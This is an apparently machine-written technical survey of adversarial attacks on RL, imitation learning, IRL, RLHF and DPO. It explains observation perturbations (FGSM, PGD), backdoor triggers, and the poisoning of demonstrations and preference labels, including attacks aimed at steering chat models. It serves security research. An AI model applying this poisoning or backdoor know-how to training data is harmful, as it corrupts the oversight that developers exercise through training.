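# Adversarial attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning and RLHF, and what transfers between them

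## Four ways of learning behaviour and what an attacker can change in each

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to its inputs or training data that makes it behave badly or as the attacker wants. Researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers, programs that sort images or messages into categories. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 50 papers on systems that act rather than classify, and found that attacks on them borrow heavily from the older work. But an action changes the inputs the system receives next, so the harm from one corrupted input may appear only many steps later (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

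Engineers teach a system how to act in four main ways. They can reward it for good behaviour (reinforcement learning, or RL). They can train it to copy recorded demonstrations (behavioural cloning, or BC). They can infer the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations and train the system to pursue it (inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL). Or they can ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and train the system on the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its shortcut, direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each method depends on different data, so an attacker can corrupt different things in each. An attack or defence "transfers" if it was made for one method and also works on another. Whether it does depends partly on how much the methods have in common. A self-driving car can illustrate all four methods.

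### Rewards

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the car is in a state $s$, which consists of its own position and speed, the positions of other road users, and the colour of the lights. It takes an action $a$, such as braking or turning left. A transition distribution gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number, positive if the car gets closer to its destination and negative if it hits the guardrail. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, usually a neural network in current systems, gives the probability of each action in each state.

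RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In notation close to that of Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the drives that the policy produces, $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

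The formula leaves out two facts that matter for security. First, the car observes the state only through cameras and other sensors. If an attacker tampers with them, Demontis and colleagues explain, the car takes the best action for a situation it is not in. Second, when the car learns by driving, its current policy determines where it goes, so a false reward early in training also changes the data it collects later. Offline RL lacks this feedback loop because it learns from a recorded dataset with no further driving, so the attacker corrupts a file rather than a live signal.

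### Demonstrations, copied

Nobody knows how to write down a complete reward for good driving, but recordings of good drivers are cheap. Behavioural cloning fits the policy to the recordings directly:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs and $\theta$ is the weights of the policy network. The sum is largest when the policy gives high probability to what the drivers did. The formula contains no reward or transition distribution, which fits Ho and Ermon's (2016) description of BC in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* as supervised learning over state-action pairs.

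They also name BC's standard weakness, compounding error. A small mistake puts the cloned car slightly out of its lane, in a position that the human drivers rarely occupied. The recordings contain few examples of what to do there, so the next mistake is larger, and the errors keep growing. BC therefore tends to succeed only with a great deal of data. An attacker could probably exploit this weakness, since pushing the car slightly away from the recorded states might be enough to make errors compound.

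The first stage of training a chat model, supervised fine-tuning, has the same form. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as supervised learning on high-quality data for the task at hand. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the log-probability of the token in the example response. Because of this shared form, an attack on a cloned driver can be restated as an attack on a chat model, but that does not show that the attack would work there.

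### Demonstrations, explained

IRL takes the same recordings and asks which reward function the drivers were pursuing. Taken literally, the problem has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving optimal, including the one on record. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave what became the usual way out. They described each trajectory $\zeta$ (one complete drive) by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, and assumed that its total reward is a weighted sum of those counts, $w^\top f_\zeta$, with unknown weights $w$. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a drive is then

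$$P(\zeta\mid w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\left(w^\top f_\zeta\right),$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term over all possible drives so that the probabilities sum to one. Drives with equal reward are equally probable, and a drive whose reward is higher by one unit is about 2.7 times as probable. Among all the distributions that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, this one has maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no further preference between drives.

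The learner picks the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, $L(w)$, is a simple difference:

$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid w)\,f_\zeta .$$

The term $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and the sum is the average count that the current weights predict. If the taxi drivers used more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Learning stops when the two averages, called feature expectations, match. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 such features to GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh.

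If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the demonstrators' averages is guaranteed to earn as much reward as they did, whatever the weights are. But this guarantee is relative to the recorded demonstrations, so an attacker who alters the recordings can change what the learner matches. Suppose 100 drives contain an average of 2 episodes of hard braking each, and an attacker replaces 5 of the drives with ones that contain 22 each. The average rises to 3, and the learner will match that instead.

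Gleave and Toyer concentrate on maximum causal entropy IRL, a refinement for random environments. On an icy road, the original method is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes, because it counts the randomness of the road as well as that of the driver's choices. The causal version counts only the randomness of the choices. Both versions treat a poor action as a random mistake, so they give any set of demonstrations some probability. This is sensible for honest but fallible drivers, but it also means that the model cannot reject a malicious demonstration as impossible.

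After IRL infers a reward, the engineer still has to use it to plan or to train a policy, and many IRL algorithms also run RL repeatedly in an inner loop while estimating the reward. IRL therefore depends on the environment's transitions, as RL does. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that when the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm has to sample from the environment or learn a model of it.

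### "Adversarial" imitation has no attacker in it

Two well-known methods in this family have "adversarial" in their names, so a search for attacks on imitation learning will return them, but the adversary in both is part of the training procedure.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, trains a policy together with a discriminator $D$, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* derives the method from IRL, and *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the core of the objective, which with an entropy term becomes

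$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, known only through the demonstrations, $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. The policy improves by producing pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In effect, GAIL matches the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure is the (discounted) frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. GAIL tries to match this whole distribution, whereas maximum-entropy IRL matches averages of chosen features.

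At the end of a successful run the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it is of no use as a reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by giving the discriminator a particular structure,

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ is the sum of a learned reward and a correction term. The correction term absorbs those parts of the reward that only make sense under the dynamics of the training environment. What remains is a reward that an engineer can take to a different environment and train against afresh. This is the sense of "robust" in their title: a reward learned from driving on dry roads might still produce good driving on wet ones.

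Nothing here protects against a corrupted demonstration. The algorithm begins with a set of expert trajectories and trains the discriminator to label them as the expert's, so a poisoned trajectory goes in with the genuine ones. The phrase "robust RL" has yet another meaning. Wu and colleagues define it as choosing the policy with the best return under the worst disturbance from an allowed set,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}J(\pi,\delta),$$

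where $\delta$ is a change to the transitions or rewards, $\Delta$ is the set of changes allowed, and $J$ is the resulting expected return. That is much closer to a model of an attacker, but the definition covers neither demonstrations nor human judgements.

### Preferences

People who cannot demonstrate a skill, or cannot put a number on a performance, can often still say which of two performances was better. In RLHF a judge might watch two clips of the car at the same junction and pick one. For a chat model, the judge sees a prompt $x$ and two responses. The usual assumption about such choices, and the one that Rafailov and colleagues make, is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that a hidden reward lies behind the judgements, worth $r_1$ for the first response to the prompt and $r_2$ for the second, and that

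$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A response whose reward is one unit higher is preferred about 73% of the time. To compare whole drives, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) replaces $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the discounted sum of rewards along each trajectory. This gives the maximum-entropy formula from IRL with only two drives to choose between.

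RLHF on a chat model usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The engineers then sample pairs of responses, collect the preferences, and fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the recorded comparisons. Finally they train the policy against the fitted reward:

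$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalised. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the judges evaluated.

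DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective for a reward $r$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ over all possible responses. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

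$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\right]\right)\right],$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ is positive if the trained policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference policy does, and negative if it gives a lower one.

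Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it gives most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks in the opposite order to the label. This may help an attacker who flips labels. If the policy already favours the better response by an implicit reward gap of 2, a correct label gets a weight of about 0.12 and a flipped label about 0.88. The reward-model loss in RLHF weights errors in the same way, since both losses are logistic.

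Two other features of DPO matter for attacks. Nika and colleagues observe that, as it stands, it applies only to single decisions (a prompt and a response) and not to whole drives. And when no fine-tuned model is available as a reference, Rafailov and colleagues train one by maximising the likelihood of the preferred responses, which is behavioural cloning on those responses. A flipped label would then corrupt both the reference model and the DPO loss.

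### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can directly corrupt a learning method only through something the method uses, so most of the table below follows from the objectives above.

| Method | Observations at deployment | Rewards | Transitions | Demonstrations | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Yes | Yes, during training | Yes, during training | No, unless training starts from them | No |
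| BC | Yes | None exist | Not used in training | Yes | No |
| IRL and GAIL | Yes | Only by way of demonstrations | Yes, while the policy trains | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Yes (for a chat model, the prompt) | Only by way of labels | Yes for a robot; hardly applies to a chat model | Yes, in supervised fine-tuning | Yes |
| DPO | Yes (the prompt) | None explicit | Not used | Yes, by way of the reference policy | Yes |

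Only the first column is open to attack in every row, because each method produces a policy that turns observations into actions, and an attacker can target that policy at the same point however it was trained. The methods overlap only partly in the other columns. Demonstrations matter to BC, to IRL and to the fine-tuned models from which RLHF and DPO normally start, but each uses them differently. For example, BC fits each recorded action, while maximum-entropy IRL fits an average over drives.

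### Goals, knowledge and budgets

A threat model is a set of assumptions about when the attacker acts, what they want, what they know and how much they can change. Test-time attacks alter what the trained policy observes, either by tampering with the sensor input or by placing something in the scene. Training-time attacks, also called poisoning, corrupt the data or rewards from which the policy learns.

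The simplest goal is to lower the return, so that the car drives badly in general. A more ambitious attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy. Demontis and colleagues also describe a version limited to certain states, in which the car drives normally except when, for example, it meets a yellow car. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the attacker controls when it operates. For example, the car might drive well until it comes to a stop sign with a yellow sticker, which is the trigger. The attacker has to corrupt the training data beforehand and then put the sticker on a real sign.

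A white-box attacker has the model's weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the algorithm and architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Papers do not use these labels consistently. Demontis and colleagues call an attacker white-box only if they know everything about the system, including its training data and rewards, and grey-box if they know any part of it. An attacker without the weights can train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and craft the attack on that. One way to get a surrogate is to watch the target act and copy it, which amounts to behavioural cloning.

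The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For perturbations of what a policy observes it is usually a bound $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the observation, $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a measure of its size (the largest change to any one pixel, for instance) and $\epsilon$ is the limit. A printed sticker obeys a different rule: it covers a small area but may change it completely. For poisoning, the budget is the share of the data that the attacker corrupts or the number of items added. Nika and colleagues make the budget the very thing that the attacker minimises:

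$$\min_{D}|D|\quad\text{such that}\quad\left\|\pi^\dagger-L(\bar D\cup D,\mu)\right\|_1\le\epsilon .$$

The attacker looks for the smallest set $D$ of extra comparisons that, when added to the clean set $\bar D$, makes the learner $L$ with reference policy $\mu$ produce a policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker is assumed to know the environment completely and to be able to construct a pair of trajectories with any difference in features it needs. For a chat model, this means writing a response that maps to a chosen point in the model's internal representation. Few real attackers could do that, so the reported counts of comparisons needed apply to an unusually capable attacker.

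Budgets of different types have no common unit. Changing every pixel by 1% and corrupting 1% of the comparisons are both "1%", but these figures don't show which attack is easier to carry out or harder to detect. A finding that one learning method breaks at a smaller budget than another is meaningful only if the attacker changed the same kind of thing in both.

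## What it means for an attack or a defence to transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three different claims: that one perturbation fools two policies, that one attack method works on two kinds of data, and that one defence protects two kinds of learner. Good evidence for one claim may not support the others at all.

### Perturbations, methods and defences

Perturbation transfer is the narrowest claim. The attacker computes a perturbation on one policy and applies it unchanged to another. For example, pixel changes computed for a driving policy trained by RL might also cause a policy trained by BC to miss a turn. Testing this mainly requires running the BC policy with and without the pixel changes. A similar test works for poisoned data if both learners accept that type of data, as BC and IRL do with demonstrations.

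Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied this for classifiers, with both perturbations and poisoned training data. Suppose the attacker moves an input a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The target's loss then rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its input, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attacker gets half the effect that full knowledge of the target would have given. The size of the gradient depends on the target alone, so a successful transfer may owe more to a fragile target than to a good surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add that a surrogate with a very irregular loss is a poor guide, because the attack can settle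 in a local optimum that other models lack. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. A policy makes many decisions in a row, and the formula covers only one.

Method transfer is a looser claim. The attacker keeps the procedure but changes its input, for instance by corrupting preference labels instead of rewards. Nika and colleagues did something like this in theory. They took a test from earlier work on reward poisoning that checks whether a target policy is the best one by a clear margin. The test only needs to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and three actions, that means 20 comparisons instead of 59,048, the number of other deterministic policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison is a linear inequality on the weights. A reward poisoner changes rewards until the inequalities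 hold, while Nika and colleagues' attacker adds preference data until the fitted reward model satisfies them.

But this worked only for RLHF without the KL penalty, and much of the method had to be rebuilt for each learner. With the penalty, the best policy is stochastic rather than deterministic and the list of inequalities becomes infinite, so the attack instead requires a small KL divergence from the target policy. Against DPO, the attacker aims directly at the target policy's parameters.

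A defence can transfer if its guarantee still holds in the new setting, because the proof's assumptions are true there, or if its measured benefit recurs there. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, carried over a guarantee. They applied pessimism, a principle from offline RL, to learned rewards. The learner scores each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data, and so avoids actions that the data barely cover. They proved that this works for pairwise comparisons and for maximum-entropy IRL, although the IRL guarantee is much weaker. They left open the case of comparisons between single actions in a task with many steps. The proofs assume that the data are limited but not tampered with, so they do not yet give a defence against an attacker.

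### The argument for expecting transfer

Much of the hope for transfer between IRL and RLHF rests on an argument with three premises:

- Demonstrations and comparisons are both choices by a person who tends to prefer higher reward but makes mistakes.
- IRL and reward-model fitting are therefore the same statistical procedure, maximum likelihood, applied to different choices.
- An attacker can move such an estimate a long way with a few well-chosen data points.

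If all three are true, a poisoning method that works on one should work on the other, and so should an estimator that resists poisoning.

The idea that demonstrations and comparisons are the same kind of evidence comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. In the simplest case, where every option is a trajectory, they assume that

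$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(b\,r(c)\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(b\,r(c')\right)}.$$

The number $b$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person nearly always picks the best option. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two trajectories being compared, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every trajectory the person could have produced, and the formula becomes the maximum-entropy model. Jeon and colleagues also fit physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off into this scheme, though they acknowledge that it will not suit every type of feedback.

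Zhu and colleagues made the statistical link explicit. They analysed reward-model fitting and maximum-entropy IRL as maximum-likelihood estimation under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. When the reward is $w^\top f(c)$ and $b$ is 1, each recorded choice pulls the weights by

$$f(c)-\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}P(c'\mid w)\,f(c'),$$

the features of the chosen option minus the average that the model expected. For demonstrations this is the feature-matching rule of Ziebart and colleagues. For a comparison in which the model gave the preferred option probability $p$, it reduces to $(1-p)$ times the difference in features between the two options. The equivalence is exact under their assumptions, but these include fixed features and, for IRL, actions with certain outcomes. In a chat model, training normally changes the features as well.

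The claim that a few data points can move the estimate has weaker support. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses to a prompt. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted them, and recomputed the Bradley-Terry ranking exactly. Deleting 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

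When two models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can reverse their ranking while barely changing the estimated scores. Huang and colleagues found that this sensitivity depends on the gap between their scores. They fitted a single score for each model, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no judge has seen, and they did not train a policy on the result.

### Where the argument weakens

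The record of a comparison contains both options, so an attacker can flip the label that marks which one the person preferred. A demonstration records only the trajectory the person chose, and the algorithm has to assume what the alternatives were. A label flip therefore has no exact counterpart in IRL, where the attacker has to supply a false trajectory. This takes more work but may also be more powerful, because a false demonstration can pull the reward weights towards any trajectory the environment permits, while a flipped label can pull them only along the difference between the two recorded options.

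The assumed alternatives can also be wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that this may worsen reward inference, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that the harm ranges from none to serious, depending on the type of error. An attacker who could influence which alternatives the algorithm assumes might exploit this. An ordinary comparison isn't open to this attack, since the judge sees both options.

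The number of options also affects guarantees. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of IRL grows with the number of trajectories available from a starting state. Two actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million trajectories, whereas a pairwise comparison in RLHF has only two options. Zhu and colleagues think splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the bound, so it may exaggerate the difference between IRL and RLHF. Still, a defence whose guarantee weakens as the number of options grows could be strong for RLHF and useless for IRL.

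In both methods, the planning or RL that follows can also shrink or enlarge the effect of an error in the estimated reward. Suppose the true rewards for braking and swerving are 5 and 2. If an attacker lowers the estimate for braking to 3, the car still brakes and no harm results, but if the attacker lowers it to 1.9, the car swerves.

Small errors in the estimated reward can lead to a worse policy even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the estimated reward converges on the true one as data accumulate, but the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate stays at least 0.1 units of reward below the best policy on average. This can happen because their measure of error gives little weight to actions that the data hardly cover, and the policy may choose one of these actions. Showing that poisoning moves a reward model therefore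 does not show that it harms the policy, and even a small movement may do harm.

Some BC algorithms belong to the family, with actions as the options, even though BC infers no reward. Zhu and colleagues also analyse a version of IRL in which the person chooses single actions, with probabilities that grow exponentially with each action's long-term value. Fitting that model is the same calculation as cloning with a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five BC algorithms for robot arms, not all of which fit this pattern. Implicit behavioural cloning trains by scoring the recorded action against sampled alternatives, much as in the choice formula. The simplest of the five minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, without comparing alternatives.

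Finally, attacks with equal percentage budgets can differ in strength even when both budgets are shares of the training data. Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses and 520 prefer the first. An attacker who can flip votes needs to flip 21 to change the winner, while one who can only delete votes needs to delete 41. Huang and colleagues' figure for deletion may therefore understate what flips could do to a ranking. Items also differ in how much information they contain. In a set of 1,000 drives with 500 steps each, corrupting 5% of the drives lets the attacker choose 25,000 of the actions used to train BC. In maximum-entropy IRL, the same corruption produces only 50 false feature counts among 1,000. Corrupting 5% of 1,000 comparisons changes 50 binary labels.

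The argument is a good reason to try an IRL attack on RLHF, or an RLHF attack on IRL, but a poor basis for predicting how much damage the attack will do. Robust estimators, which limit the influence of individual data points, are better candidates for transfer than most defences because they act on the step the two methods share.

### Controls

Without proper controls, an experiment can appear to show transfer where there is none. In the invented example below, an experimenter crafts a perturbation on a car trained with RL and tests it on two cars trained by behavioural cloning, each over 100 routes.

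| Test | Routes completed by clone A | Routes completed by clone B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 90 |
| Perturbation crafted on the RL-trained car | 40 | 40 |
| Random noise with the same size limit | 46 | 87 |

The last row is needed to tell the two results apart, because without it both look like strong transfer. Clone A does almost as badly under random noise as under the attack, and a gap of 6 routes in 100 could easily be chance. Clone A copes poorly with any disturbed image, so the attacker gained little or nothing from the RL-trained car. For clone B, the attack's particular pattern clearly matters.

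Even this does not show that attacks carry over from RL to BC. Suppose clone B and the RL-trained car use the same pretrained image encoder to process camera images. The experimenter retrains clone B with a different encoder, and it then completes 89 routes without the attack and 84 with it. The perturbation mostly attacked the shared encoder. It would probably work on other policies built on that encoder, which may matter a great deal in practice, but its success on the original clone B is little evidence about the learning methods.

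Kalra and colleagues included several of these controls. They limited every perturbation in their transfer tests to 16 of 256 brightness levels per pixel and also tested random noise within that limit. One of their policies combines a recurrent network with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It lifts a cube in 95% of clean trials and in 11% under a perturbation crafted on implicit behavioural cloning, which matches their headline figure of an 88% reduction. Under random noise it succeeds in only 41% of trials, so noise alone could account for 54 of the 84 percentage points lost. The remaining 30 points are uncertain too, because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 36 points under noise and 19 under the attack.

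A low clean score can also make an attack look ineffective. Their implicit behavioural cloning policy moves a can into its bin in only 2% of clean trials. Its similar scores under attack are not evidence of robustness, because its success rate could hardly fall further.

All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, ResNet-18, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or the task itself. Testing different learning methods with the same encoder, and then the same method with different encoders, could separate some of these explanations. Shared components do seem to matter in models that take both images and text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 such models and reports no broadly transferable attack, but it does report partial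 transfer between some models that started from identical weights.

Poisoning experiments need similar controls. Instead of random noise, the control for an attack is random corruption with the same budget, such as flipping the same number of labels chosen at random. If this does as much harm as the attack, the attacker's method of choosing labels adds nothing. To test a defence, the experimenter has to run the learner with and without it, both under the same attack and on clean data, because a defence may reduce performance as much as the attack it prevents.

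## Perturbed observations and how far they carry from one policy to another

An attacker who can alter a policy's observations must still work out which small change will do the most damage. If the attacker has the policy's weights, this is a calculus problem that three standard methods solve approximately.

### Computing a perturbation

Suppose a policy's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top s$, and an attacker could change each input by at most $\epsilon$. To increase the output as much as possible, the attacker would raise every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lower every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, which gives $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Each change is tiny, but they all push the output the same way. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play Atari games from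 four 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the combined effect on a linear policy of that size would equal that of switching 28 inputs of average weight from black to white.

A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it is often close to it, and the gradient then takes the place of $w$. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

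$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s\,\ell(\theta,s,a)\right).$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the policy with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$, so the attacker moves the observation in the direction that makes this choice less likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$s^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(s^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s\,\ell(\theta,s^{(k)},a)\right)\right).$$

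If a step moves any input more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings it back to that limit. PGD can follow bends in the loss that a single step misses, so it usually does more harm than FGSM for the same $\epsilon$.

Both methods need a new calculation for every frame, while the car is driving. A universal perturbation avoids this by using one $\delta$ for all observations:

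$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),a\right)\right].$$

Kalra and colleagues compute a single perturbation $\delta$ iteratively. In each iteration, they add the current $\delta$ to every recorded observation, sum the gradients over the whole dataset, take one signed step, and bring $\delta$ back within the size limit. The attacker does this in advance, then adds the final $\delta$ to every frame.

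The limit can also apply to the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Huang and colleagues set this total to $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs, and this version of FGSM puts all of it into the inputs with the largest gradients. At $\epsilon=0.001$ that is enough to switch about 28 inputs completely. In Pong, an attack of this type drew a false ball below the real one and the policy missed its shot. For a given $\epsilon$ these attacks did the most damage, and the linear picture suggests that this is because the same total change all goes to the inputs that matter most.

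### Attacking the return or the imitation loss

To lower a policy's return, an attacker has to know which actions are costly. One way is to use the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, and to look for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;Q\left(s,\pi(s+\delta)\right).$$

$Q$ takes the true state because the perturbation changes the car's observation, not its position. The attacker needs the rewards or a value estimate learned from them.

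Raising the imitation loss takes less information. The attacker only needs to know the right action in each state, and in BC the demonstrations supply it. Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained by RL in the same way. They assumed that the trained policy already plays well, treated its preferred action as the correct one, and perturbed the image to make that action less likely. The attack uses no reward, even though the policy learned from rewards, so a loss-raising attack works on either kind of policy. Kalra and colleagues contrast their own attacks with RL attacks, which they describe as dependent on rewards and on repeated interaction with the environment. That description fits many RL attacks, but the difference comes from the attack's objective rather than from how the policy was trained.

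A loss-raising attack treats every wrong action as equally useful, even though some do far more harm than others. Drifting ten centimetres to the left does no harm when a car is on an empty motorway but could be fatal when it is beside a cyclist. A perturbation that often changes a policy's actions may therefore do little harm, so results that count changed actions should be read more cautiously than results that count failed tasks.

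### Transfer between policies trained by reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues' experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later work. They trained policies for four Atari games using DQN, which learns the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one, and TRPO and A3C, which adjust the policy directly. An attacker with full access to the weights could often cut the score by half or more while changing each pixel by at most 0.001. A change that small disappears when the image is saved in the usual 8-bit format, so the attacker would have to alter numbers inside the system rather than tamper with the scene or an 8-bit camera feed.

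They then crafted perturbations on one policy and applied them to another. Perturbations did the most damage to the policy they were crafted on, less to policies trained by the same algorithm from different random starting weights, and least to policies trained by a different algorithm. But transfer between algorithms still significantly lowered the score in most games, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. When the limit applied to the total change, transfer between algorithms was in most cases nearly as damaging as an attack with full access to the target policy. This may be because any Pong policy has to react to a false ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole image may depend on the details of one network.

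All the policies had the same architecture, so the comparison isolates the learning algorithm fairly well. But the plots don't show how the policies perform under random noise, so some of the apparent transfer could just be sensitivity to any perturbation.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, looked for states from which simulated robots later fall. They took a state from a safe run, slightly changed the robot's joint angles, speeds or position, and let the policy continue. They scored each run by how close the robot came to breaking a safety rule, such as a minimum height. They chose the next state to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and needs no gradients.

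For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they compared policies from three RL algorithms, A2C, PPO and TRPO. The A2C policy was brought down by 98% of the states that brought down the PPO policy and 97% of those that brought down the TRPO policy. Only 13% of the states found for A2C and 23% of those found for TRPO brought down the PPO policy. On the four-legged Ant, more than 78% of the states found for one policy worked against every other policy, while on HalfCheetah the states found for one policy rarely worked against any other.

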